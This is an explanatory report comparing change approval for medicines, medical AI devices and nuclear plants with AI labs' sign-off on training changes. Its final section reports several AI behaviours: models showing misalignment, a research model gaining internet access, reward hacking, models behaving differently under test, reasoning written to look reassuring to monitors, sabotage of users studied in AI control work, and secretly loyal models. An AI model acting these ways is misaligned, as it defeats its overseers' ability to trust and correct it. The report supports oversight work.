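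Almost four years passed between the reformulation and the 2002 paper. The disease was too rare for an ordinary trial to detect. At 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years, a trial of 1,000 patients lasting a year would have had about a one-in-six chance of including even one case. For a 95% chance, the company would have needed to follow nearly 17,000 patients for a year.

Researchers still dispute the cause. Company scientists concluded that polysorbate 80 had drawn chemicals out of the uncoated rubber stoppers in prefilled syringes, and that these chemicals provoked the immune response. Huub Schellekens and Wim Jiskoot, two Dutch pharmaceutical scientists, doubted this and thought it more likely that the new formula was less stable and allowed the protein to form clumps, which the immune system can mistake for a microbe. Poor refrigeration and injection under the skin, rather than into a vein,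 may also have contributed.

The later fall in cases did not settle the argument over their cause, because several remedies were introduced close together. In December 2002, European authorities told doctors to stop giving Eprex under the skin to patients with chronic kidney disease. In 2003 the company introduced coated stoppers, and hospitals tightened storage and handling. Bennett's group reported that the rate fell by 83% worldwide after the new procedures for storage, handling and administration. The removal of albumin cannot fully explain the cases either, since the old formula had a higher rate than competing products in the same years.

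US rules would put a change of inactive ingredient in the top tier, which requires prior approval, but that approval alone would probably not have prevented the harm. Regulators had requested this change for a sensible safety reason, and the tests of the time gave them no grounds to refuse it. The ICH's Q5E guideline, finished in November 2004, covers several of the suspected factors, including substances leaching from containers and the possibility that injection under the skin provokes more immune reactions than injection into a vein.

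### Myozyme: the same medicine from a larger tank

With Myozyme, the FDA was much less willing to assume that a changed product was equivalent. Myozyme treats Pompe disease, an inherited enzyme shortage that causes progressive muscle weakness and, in babies, usually death from heart failure. The FDA approved the drug, made by the biotechnology company Genzyme, in April 2006. Genzyme's 160-litre tanks could not meet demand, so the company moved to 2,000-litre tanks.

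In 2008, the FDA decided that the medicine from the larger tanks was a different product. The enzyme's sugar chains, which affect how well muscle cells absorb it, were different. Genzyme could not sell it in the United States as Myozyme and had to apply for a separate licence. Regulators elsewhere, including in Europe, had accepted it under the original name.

Genzyme was already running a trial that gave 90 older children and adults either the larger-tank product or a placebo for 18 months. By the end, the treated patients could walk somewhat further and breathe somewhat better. The FDA licensed the product as Lumizyme in May 2010, at first only for patients aged eight and over whose disease had begun after infancy. Manufacturing problems at Genzyme's plant caused part of the delay. In the meantime, the company gave the medicine free to some severely ill American adults under a special access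 programme.

In August 2014, after reviewing newer data, the FDA concluded that Myozyme and Lumizyme were chemically and biochemically comparable, and it extended Lumizyme's licence to patients of all ages. The agency's earlier caution had left US patients waiting years for a dependable supply of a medicine that doctors in other countries were already prescribing. The later finding doesn't prove the 2008 decision was wrong, since the agency had less evidence then and the patients most at risk were infants.

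### Waiting for regulators around the world

A company that sells a medicine worldwide has to repeat the approval process in many countries. *Industry One-Voice-of-Quality (1VQ) Solutions* (Ramnarine, Vinther and colleagues, 2020) reports that a single change usually takes years to be approved in all of them, even if it reduces the risk to patients. Industry estimates of three to five years are common. Countries also ask for different information about the same product (Lo Surdo, Cauchon and colleagues, *A Vision for ICH Q12*, 2021), so the company has to maintain several versions of its documents.

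Until the last country approves a change, the company may have to make both the old and new versions and keep their stocks separate. That may cost more than a modest improvement is worth. But some changes are unavoidable because equipment wears out and suppliers close. Ramnarine and colleagues describe companies whose obligations conflict because good manufacturing practice in one country requires a change that another country has not yet approved. They argue that the delays slow improvement and can cause shortages.

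Senior quality managers at more than 20 drug companies sponsored the paper, and those companies would benefit from lighter rules. But the argument has some independent support. In a 2019 report to Congress on drug shortages, the FDA named logistical and regulatory obstacles to recovering from a disruption as one of three root causes. The other two were low profits on older drugs and a market that does not reward reliable manufacturing.

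Ramnarine and colleagues want companies with good quality systems to handle more changes internally, or to notify regulators instead of waiting for approval. They also want regulators to rely on one another's assessments. The FDA has accepted part of this. In 2006 guidance, it acknowledged that a company with a modern quality system and a good understanding of its process can make many changes safely without prior approval. An annex to Q10 offers similar flexibility, but Ramnarine and colleagues complain that in the 12 years after ICH adopted it, regulators never explained how a company could prove that its system was effective. Sharing assessments would save time without giving companies more discretion, but internal approval would rely more on quality units, where inspectors have often found fault.

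### Agreeing on changes in advance

Companies can also save time by agreeing with the FDA on the evidence for a change before they make it. Under a comparability protocol, a manufacturer describes a type of change, the tests it will run and the results it must obtain. The FDA reviews the protocol as a top-tier change. If it approves, the company can later make the change, run the tests and report it in a lower tier. One protocol can cover several related changes or several products. The company generally needs prior approval again to alter the protocol, so it can't relax the required results on its own.

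The FDA's *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2021), which began as an ICH guideline, extends this approach. The company and the regulator agree on a list of established conditions, the parts of the process and its controls needed to ensure quality. The company must report any change to an established condition. It can change supporting details under its own quality system, though inspectors may check how it made those changes. A central document lists the established conditions and the reporting tier for each.

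The list depends on how well the company understands its process. If it can show that varying the stirring speed within a wide range doesn't affect the product, it may not have to report changes within that range. If it knows little about the effect of stirring speed, it will probably have to keep the speed fixed or report every adjustment. This gives companies a commercial reason to study their processes. Adoption of the guideline has been uneven, and EU law initially kept it from taking full effect, which disappointed the industry association PDA.

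### Pre-approved updates for medical AI

The FDA uses a similar arrangement for medical devices that contain machine-learned software, such as programs that look for tumours in scans. Developers improve these programs by retraining them, and filing a new application for every update would be slow. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) summarises an early version of the scheme, which paired a list of expected changes with a protocol for making them. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022. The agency finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

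A predetermined change control plan, as the FDA calls it, now has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the developer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, and sets the score each test must reach. In the impact assessment, the developer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes could affect one another and what their combined effect could be.

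For example, a developer whose software flags collapsed lungs on X-rays could get advance approval for a plan to retrain it on images from two more brands of scanner. The plan might require the new version to match the old one's accuracy on a test set the training team has never seen. The developer could release the new version without another application if it passed, but would have to keep the old version in use if it failed.

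The FDA will consider plans to improve accuracy, add new types of input and make some limited changes to how people use the device, such as improving its performance for a particular group of patients. The device must stay within its intended use, so a plan for the X-ray software could not turn it into a cancer detector. The agency also will not give general permission to improve the model, because it expects a limited number of specific changes that the developer can test. A developer needs to submit a new application if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

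Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a change plan, Congress also requires the comparison to be with the version that the FDA originally reviewed, before any updates under the plan. This prevents a competitor from using a series of unreviewed updates as its starting point.

The first well-known example came in February 2020, when the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future modifications. By mid-2025 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,200 entries, but only a small minority had such plans. The FDA publishes its authorisation of a plan, but the developer documents the updates in its own quality system and does not submit a new application for each. So outsiders usually cannot tell how many updates followed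 or whether patients benefited.

An update can meet every condition in its plan and still confuse the people who use the device. Ferrario and Hatherley are concerned that the same input may produce a different output after an update, and that the user cannot find out why. For example, a radiologist who learned that the old version often mistook a fold of skin for a collapsed lung may keep dismissing similar warnings after retraining has fixed the fault. Announcing every update would overwhelm doctors with notices, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling them only about changes large enough to affect how far they should rely on the device.

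## How does a nuclear plant stay within its licence when something is changed?

The operator of a US nuclear plant can make many changes without asking the regulator, and unlike the maker of a medical device, it does not have to describe them in advance. It checks each proposed change against eight criteria, and if any of them applies, it must obtain a licence amendment before making the change. The criteria compare the altered plant with its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it has to withstand. The system therefore works only if that report, the other documents and the plant match.

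### Requirements, documents and plant

A reactor can run for 60 years or more, and in that time its operator replaces pumps, cables, control systems and sometimes components weighing hundreds of tonnes. As at NASA, configuration management has to keep three things in agreement: the design requirements (what the plant has to be able to do), the documents (drawings, procedures, calculations and parts lists) and the physical plant. This model comes from ANSI/NIRMA CM 1.0, a standard by the Nuclear Information and Records Management Association, a US industry body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also uses it in its guidance.

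Any two of the plant's requirements, documents and equipment can stop matching. Suppose an electrician moves a cable and nobody corrects the drawing. The plant still meets its requirements, but the next crew may cut the power to the wrong pump. If a storekeeper supplies a valve that fits the pipe but closes too slowly, the plant no longer meets its requirements, although the drawing still shows a valve in the right place. Engineers may also work out that an emergency pump has to deliver more water than they had thought. If nobody updates the test procedure, the pump will keep passing a test that is too easy.

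When staff find a mismatch between the plant, its drawings and its requirements, they must decide which one to correct before they change anything. The plant itself may be right, because the drawing may be out of date or the requirement may be stricter than it needs to be for safety. Under the standard, someone must also authorise every change, and the operator must be able to verify that all three still agree.

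### Millstone

For years, the Millstone plant in Connecticut refuelled a reactor in ways that did not match its safety documents. To refuel a reactor, workers move used fuel into a deep pool of water that cools it. The safety analysis report for Millstone Unit 1 described moving about a third of the fuel in a normal refuelling, but workers routinely moved all of it, which put more heat into the pool. Sometimes they also started sooner after shutdown than the plant's own limits allowed. George Galatis, an engineer at the owner, Northeast Utilities, noticed the conflict in 1992 and spent years pressing the company, and then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to deal with it.

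*Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three Millstone reactors were out of service. Reviews uncovered many other differences between the plant and its documents. The NRC would not allow a restart until independent engineers had checked the corrections and the commissioners had voted. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but the company closed Unit 1 permanently. The NRC also required every US operator to explain under oath how it knew its plant matched its design documents.

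Moving all the fuel into the pool can be safe if the pool's cooling system can remove the heat. At Millstone, this practice became routine before anyone had properly compared it with the safety analysis.

The affair also drew attention to the rule that should have triggered that comparison, section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations. NRC staff and the industry had long disagreed about what it meant. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997) set out the staff's position where industry practice differed from it. Under the old wording, an operator needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", which, read literally, covered even the slightest increase.

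The NRC proposed new wording (Federal Register, 1998) and published the final rule the following year (Federal Register, 1999). *Plans for Final Rule* (Travers, 1999) says the aim was to clarify which changes an operator must evaluate and which the NRC must approve. The new rule allowed minimal increases. Documents came under much closer scrutiny in the years after Millstone, but operators also gained clearer permission to make small changes without NRC approval.

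### Screening and the eight questions

NRC guidance sets out three steps: deciding whether the rule applies, screening the proposal, and evaluating it. The rule does not apply if another regulation has more specific criteria for that kind of change. If the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence, the operator needs a licence amendment regardless of the evaluation's result.

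Screening determines whether the proposal counts as a change. Under the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a change is a modification, addition or removal that affects one of the plant's design functions, the way staff perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. Fitting a slower valve to an emergency cooling line is a change, but repainting an office is not. The definition also covers procedures, including the time that the safety analysis allows operators to respond.

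The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote the guidance that most operators follow, and the NRC has endorsed it. The guidance limits full evaluation mainly to changes with an adverse effect, so a faster valve might not need one. This screening step matters a lot because nobody asks the eight questions about a proposal that the engineers have screened out.

For the remaining proposals, the engineers answer these questions in writing:

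1. Would an accident that the report already covers become more frequent, by more than a minimal amount?
2. Would equipment important to safety become more likely to malfunction, by more than a minimal amount?
3. Would an accident that the report covers have worse consequences, by more than a minimal amount?
4. Would a malfunction of that equipment have worse consequences, by more than a minimal amount?
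5. Could the change cause a type of accident that nobody has evaluated?
6. Could it make equipment important to safety malfunction with a result that nobody has evaluated?
7. Would it exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel?
8. Would it depart from the method of analysis that the report uses?

If any answer is "yes", the change goes to the NRC, which reviews it and gives the public a chance to request a hearing. Otherwise, the operator can go ahead. It must keep the written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, so the NRC may not hear about a change until long after staff have made it. NRC inspectors examine only a sample of the evaluations. The operator keeps records of plant changes until the licence ends and records of procedure changes for five years.

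An AI lab could draw up similar questions for its training recipes, but the eight nuclear questions all compare a change with an existing safety analysis, so the lab would have to write one first.

### "More than a minimal increase"

The regulation does not define "minimal", and engineers often rely on judgement. When they have numbers, the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance gives them limits. It allows a change to make an accident up to 10% more frequent, or more than that if the accident would still be expected less than once in a million years. A change may at most double the likelihood that a component malfunctions.

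For consequences, the limit depends on how much room is left below the legal maximum. If *D* is the radiation dose that engineers calculated before the change, *D′* the dose after it, *L* the legal limit and *G* the NRC's guideline for that type of accident, the increase is minimal when

*D′ − D ≤ 0.1 × (L − D)* and *D′ ≤ G*

Suppose the calculated dose is 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose), the legal limit is 25 and the guideline is 6.3. The first condition would allow an increase of 2 rem, to 7, but the second limits the dose to 6.3.

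Small increases can add up. The rule treats the safety analysis report as including changes the operator has already made, so each new comparison starts from the modified plant. Eight successive increases of 10% would more than double an accident's frequency, although each would be minimal by itself. Aviation and drug regulators try to prevent this drift by considering earlier changes together. For nuclear plants, the dose guideline sets a fixed ceiling on consequences, but there is no such ceiling on repeated 10% increases in frequency.

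### Why a new calculation counts as a change

The eighth question covers changes to the plant's safety calculations. An operator can make a plant look safer without physically changing it by replacing a cautious calculation with a less cautious one.

Suppose a containment building can withstand a pressure of 60 units, and the approved method predicts a peak of 57 in the worst accident. The operator wants to make a modification that would raise the prediction to 61. A newer computer program predicts 56 with the modification, which is within the limit, but it might have predicted 52 without it. In that case, the modification adds four units under either method, and the operator has offset the increase by switching to a less cautious method.

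According to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC's July 2026 proposal to revise its reactor rules, the agency's staff held in 1997 that comparing results from two different methods was not valid. Engineers had to use the same acceptable method to analyse the plant before and after the change.

An operator may alter part of an approved method without NRC approval if the results stay essentially the same or become more conservative, meaning that the prediction moves closer to the limit. A revision that moves the prediction further from the limit generally needs approval. NRC records on the industry guidance give an example of essentially the same results, in which engineers ran a method on two kinds of computer and the answers always differed by less than 1%, within the calculation's margin of error. An operator may also switch to an entirely different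 method if the NRC has already approved it for that use.

The rule may lead operators to keep using an old method to avoid the work of an amendment, even when a newer, less pessimistic one is also more accurate.

### Independent checking

Section 50.59 determines who must approve a change. Appendix B of the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, which the NRC's predecessor adopted in 1970, covers the quality of the engineering. It contains 18 criteria for equipment that the plant relies on for safety.

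The criterion on design control requires operators to translate the design requirements correctly into drawings, specifications and procedures. Someone other than the designer must check the design, but can work for the same company. The checker can review the design, repeat the calculation by a different or simpler method, or test a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. Design changes, including those that workers make on site, need controls as strict as those for the original design. The organisation that made the original design must approve the changes unless the operator appoints another organisation to do it.

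Other criteria cover purchasing, document control, tests, audits and the correction of faults. Quality assurance staff must have enough authority, and enough independence from cost and schedule pressures, to identify problems and make sure they are solved. An operator can hire contractors to do the work but remains responsible for it.

### San Onofre

In a pressurised-water reactor, the water that touches the fuel flows through thousands of thin metal tubes in a steam generator. Its heat boils a separate supply of water outside the tubes, and that steam drives the turbine. If a tube bursts, radioactive water can escape into the steam system and from there out of the containment building.

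Southern California Edison replaced the ageing steam generators at its San Onofre plant between 2009 and 2011. The new ones, from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had to fit the same space and do the same job, but each had 377 more tubes, and the tubes were made of a different alloy and held by a different support structure. Mitsubishi had removed a central column to make room. The NRC approved related changes to the technical specifications, but Edison concluded under section 50.59 that the new design itself did not need a licence amendment.

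On 31 January 2012, operators shut down Unit 3 because a tube was leaking in one of its steam generators, which had been in use for less than a year. The NRC reported that little radioactivity had escaped and that it posed no danger to the public. Inspectors then found that hundreds of tubes in Unit 3 had been rubbing against their neighbours, and eight tubes failed pressure tests. Unit 2, which was already shut for refuelling, had two tubes with that kind of wear.

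The tubes had been vibrating in the fast-moving mixture of steam and water. Above a critical speed, the flow feeds energy into a tube's motion faster than the tube can lose it, and the vibration grows. Designers therefore calculate a stability ratio,

*R = V / V_c*

where *V* is the speed of the flow and *V_c* is the critical speed, and keep *R* below 1. The critical speed falls when the steam is too dry to damp the motion or the supports hold the tubes too loosely. NRC investigators found that Mitsubishi's computer program had underestimated flow speeds by a factor of three or four. With an error that large, a calculated ratio of 0.3 would really be between 0.9 and 1.2.

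The supports also did little to stop the tubes from moving in the plane of their U-shaped bends. Edison and Mitsubishi said nobody had seen this type of instability in a working steam generator before. They attributed the difference between the two units to Mitsubishi having built Unit 3's generators to tighter tolerances. This improvement apparently left the tubes pressing less firmly against their supports.

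None of the eight questions could reliably have exposed the fault, because the engineers would have answered them using the faulty calculation. An independent check would have been more likely to expose it. After the leak, engineers modelled the generators with another program and got much higher flow speeds. Appendix B lists an alternative calculation as one way to check a design but does not require one. In 2013 the NRC cited Edison for failing to verify that the design was adequate, a violation of the design-control criterion.

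The NRC's inspector general examined the use of section 50.59 in an October 2014 report. NRC inspectors had reviewed Edison's evaluation in 2009 and missed shortcomings in it. The inspector general concluded that there was therefore no assurance that Edison had been right to proceed without a licence amendment, but did not conclude that Edison needed one. In 2012, an NRC inspection team had found that Edison reviewed the major design changes appropriately, although the team left open a question about new methods of analysis.

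Edison maintained that it had followed the rule and that Mitsubishi was at fault. In a 2004 letter, an Edison vice-president warned Mitsubishi that the new generators were not like-for-like replacements and that design flaws could lead to tube wear. Senator Barbara Boxer released the letter in 2013 as evidence that Edison had known the change was significant. Edison said the letter showed how carefully it had supervised its supplier. An arbitration tribunal later found that Mitsubishi had breached its contract, but awarded Edison only about $125 million because the contract capped damages.

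According to Mitsubishi's own report on the causes, the design team knew that the steam would be unusually dry and considered ways to reduce the problem. It rejected them for several reasons, including that they might make the design harder to justify under section 50.59. The companies did not think at the time that they were giving up anything needed for safety. Still, the team had considered the approval threshold when making design decisions, as Boeing staff had when they chose to describe MCAS as part of an existing system.

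Edison asked to restart Unit 2 at 70% power. In May 2013 a licensing board ruled that this amounted to a licence amendment, which entitled opponents to a hearing. On 7 June, Edison announced that it would close both reactors permanently because it did not know when, or whether, it could restart either of them. If the NRC had done a prior review, someone might have questioned the flow calculation, but the reviewers would have needed to look beyond Mitsubishi's results.

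### Proposed changes in 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations. The order called for final rules within 18 months, by November 2026 (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). The agency published its main proposal for reactors that July and took comments until the end of August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The proposal includes two changes to section 50.59.

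One would let operators use numerical risk estimates to answer the first two questions. Most US plants already have a model that estimates how often an accident would damage the reactor core, and how often one would release a large amount of radioactivity early. If a change raised these estimates only very slightly, the operator could treat it as minimal. This would apply only if the NRC had accepted the model for an earlier application, the model fully covered the proposed change, and the plant kept its safety margins and layers of backup protection. Operators could still rely on engineering judgement instead.

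This could make decisions more consistent. But a risk model can be no more accurate than the failure rates it uses, and rates from older steam generators would probably not have predicted what happened at San Onofre.

The other change would loosen the eighth question. An operator could adopt a new method of analysis without approval if the NRC had already approved the operator's programme for checking such methods. The programme would have to test whether a model solves its equations correctly, whether its predictions match reality, and how uncertain they are. The NRC says it would then focus on the process that shows models are credible rather than on individual models, and it cites FDA guidance from 2023 as a precedent. It would approve a separate process for each method of evaluation, because one generic process could not suit every type of reactor. A rigorous programme might well catch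 an error like Mitsubishi's, but the company that wants to use the new method would run the checks.

The proposal would also let some new plants use Appendix T instead of Appendix B, which critics consider inflexible and poorly suited to software. Appendix T has explicit requirements for software and would be open only to plants that closely follow a design already built and operated. The NRC says it may no longer need to oversee those plants' suppliers.

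None of this had taken effect by late October 2026. That month, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC had finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, a different rule on using evidence from government test reactors. NukeWorker's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* gave December as the expected date for the final version of the July proposal.

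## What sign-off have AI labs and researchers proposed for training changes?

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that a frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue only with written safety documentation and the agreement of several senior managers. It hopes the documentation will develop into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other labs' published rules mostly concern finished models.

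The proposal followed a summer of safety problems at OpenAI. In August, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they pursued goals their developers had not intended. In September, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

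### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* came out during the September halt. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (a detailed summary on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn), the documentation has to cover:

- Training. People and software check the datasets, and engineers adjust the graders. AI agents look for faulty practice tasks and repair them, so that the model does not learn to earn high scores without doing the work. The team also watches for signs that the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.
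- Containment. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Testers keep attacking the sandbox and the systems around it to find weaknesses, and the company stores records of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring. Automatic monitors have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably, and staff have a set time to respond to urgent alerts.

Approval then works as follows.

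1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If staff do not acknowledge an urgent alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company pauses every run that depends on it.
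5. After a serious incident, researchers repeat parts of the training with some elements removed to find the cause. The company publishes the findings and tells affected outsiders as soon as possible.

The dissenting report is the most unusual part. Nuclear design checkers are independent too, but they do not have to argue against the design.

Individual vetoes help less than they might seem to, because the reviewers all read the same safety case. If three reviewers each had a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw and judged independently, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if the training team did not know about the flaw, all three reviewers may fail to ask about it. Many FAA staff were in that position with MCAS.

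The guidelines also make the research heads and vice-presidents in charge of a run accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. These managers are also among the reviewers, so a manager who wants the run to succeed can help judge it, but can't overrule a colleague's veto.

### Tracing a misaligned model's outputs

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that OpenAI also wants to be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers, and undo the effects. This would address the problem of model lineage seen in NVIDIA's chain of models.

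To trace a faulty model's effects, a lab needs records of which model wrote each training example and which scored each answer. Staff list the datasets the faulty model wrote and the scores it gave, then the models trained on either. They repeat this for each of those models until they find no new ones.

A lab can delete a dataset, but it cannot reliably remove the data's influence from a trained model's weights. The safest remedy is usually to return to a checkpoint from before the model saw the data and train again. The later the fault is discovered, the more training the lab has to repeat.

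### What is in force

In September, OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice and expected to revise them. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes protections at three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release.

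| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Frontier training without live internet access | In force by November |
| A central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order | In force by November |
| Review before a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to release | In force by November |
| Dissenting report, individual vetoes, pauses when a finding undermines the case, tracing of outputs | OpenAI was introducing them in September |
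| Safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors | Long-term aim |

The first two measures limit the damage a model can do during training. They would help if a bad recipe change got through, but they do not require anyone to assess the change beforehand.

### A run, a model or a single change

OpenAI's September guidelines apply to a training run, and its November reviews apply to a model about to move to a new stage. Its older rules also apply to models. Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and advises whether the model is safe to deploy. OpenAI's May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework covers models it has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally. None of these rules requires separate approval for a single recipe change.

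In the earlier example, an AI agent proposes replacing 3% of the reinforcement-learning tasks. If it did so between runs, the next safety case would cover the whole pool of tasks, and the reviewers would have no particular reason to ask about the 3,100 new ones. If it did so during a run, someone, probably on the training team, would have to decide whether the swap could invalidate the existing safety case. The agents that repair faulty tasks also change the recipe, perhaps many times in one run.

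Approving whole runs makes sense because recipe changes interact, and a reviewer who saw them one at a time could miss a harmful combination. Reviewing each change would also take far more time. But a safety case for a run does not necessarily show what has changed since the previous run.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. Developers generally avoid letting graders score this reasoning, because the model might learn to write reassuring thoughts while doing something else. OpenAI found that some of its training had scored the reasoning by mistake, and it published an analysis of the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the analysis and argued that AI companies should have outsiders check whether their evidence supports their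 claims about risk.

A training team could write in its safety case, wrongly but in good faith, that graders never see the model's reasoning, and three senior reviewers could believe it. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the statement with the code that was running, as NASA's auditors compare a product with its documents.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish

Most formal decisions at the other leading labs are also about models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that the policies it first studied in 2024 all used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to automate AI research. They also included tests during training and conditions for halting development.

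Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to fully reassess a model after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. Google DeepMind aimed in its 2024 framework to test again after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning.

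The time limits stop a lab from making small improvements indefinitely without a new assessment, much as the FAA considers earlier changes to an aircraft together. But both triggers measure the amount of training. A new grader could make a model less honest without using more computing power, and the lab might not test the model again for months.

Labs assign approval to different bodies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, Anthropic planned to write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. High-risk cases would go to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promises to pause unilaterally. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. In September 2025, Google DeepMind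 said it would review safety cases before releasing models at certain capability levels and before large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

Both companies publish less about how they approve changes during training. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said two people would have to authorise access to model weights and mentioned "enhanced change management protocols", but did not describe them. Mowshowitz writes that an Anthropic risk report describes rewinding the training of its Mythos model after an alignment mistake. To do that, the company needed an earlier checkpoint and a rough idea of when the mistake began.

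### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the law should make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. His plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the regulated companies.

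The FDA's waiting periods delay the sale of a changed medicine, while Amodei's would delay a new model's work inside the company. Evaluators would have time to find a fault before the model could pass it to a successor through data, code or grades. If a lab produced a much stronger model every six months, its newest model would be unavailable for internal work for a third to half of the time.

Two or three months may be too short to reveal some faults. Doctors needed almost four years to recognise what had happened with Eprex. Someone would also have to decide which models are "much stronger", and changes to an older model's recipe would not trigger the wait.

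OpenAI has suggested common checkpoints in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At each capability threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI argues that shared rules would stop a cautious lab from losing ground to its competitors, but it has not set the threshold or explained how a lab would pass.

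Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that several practices for managing them have not kept up. AISI wants to develop voluntary best practice with AI companies and does not seek to impose requirements, though the work could later inform formal standards. Unlike aviation's DO-178C, AISI's recommendations do not offer companies a way to comply with a law.

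### The edits to Grok

A chatbot's system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Editing it does not change the model's weights, so it is not a training change, but a company still has to decide who may edit it. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI repeatedly had trouble with the system prompt for its chatbot, Grok.

In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had modified Grok's instructions without authorisation, bypassing its existing review process. The company promised new checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review, published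 the instructions and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

In July, Grok posted praise of Hitler. xAI blamed a software update, live for about 16 hours, that gave Grok old instructions, including one to be unafraid of offending politically correct people. The company did not call this update unauthorised. The rule it adopted in May was aimed at employees who bypassed review, but a reviewer can also approve a harmful change without foreseeing its effects. Thousands of machine-written practice tasks would be much harder to judge by reading them than these instructions, which were a few sentences of ordinary English.

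### Separating the proposer from the approver

The May edit to Grok took effect because the person who wanted it could also deploy it. Accountants and computer-security specialists guard against this by separating duties, so that nobody can approve their own change. In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic recommended a version called two-party control for all systems used to build, host and run frontier models.

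Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for work done by AI. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested ways to use a capable model that might be trying to sabotage its users. The capable model writes code, and a weaker model that the researchers trust rates how suspicious each piece looks. People have time to inspect only a few pieces, so they choose the most suspicious.

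Under the same principle, an AI research agent could draft a change to the training recipe but could not merge it, choose its reviewer or edit the tests it has to pass. This separation matters most for changes that last. The harm from one bad answer may end there, but the effect of altered training data can persist in the weights and pass to later models. Separation may achieve little if the approver is another copy of the same model, or a closely related model with the same blind spots. NVIDIA, for example, had Gemma grade its own translations.

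In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that a few insiders could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and called for audits and security strong enough to stop even senior staff from doing this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests internal audit as another check. Internal auditors examine whether other people's controls work, so they should not run those controls themselves.

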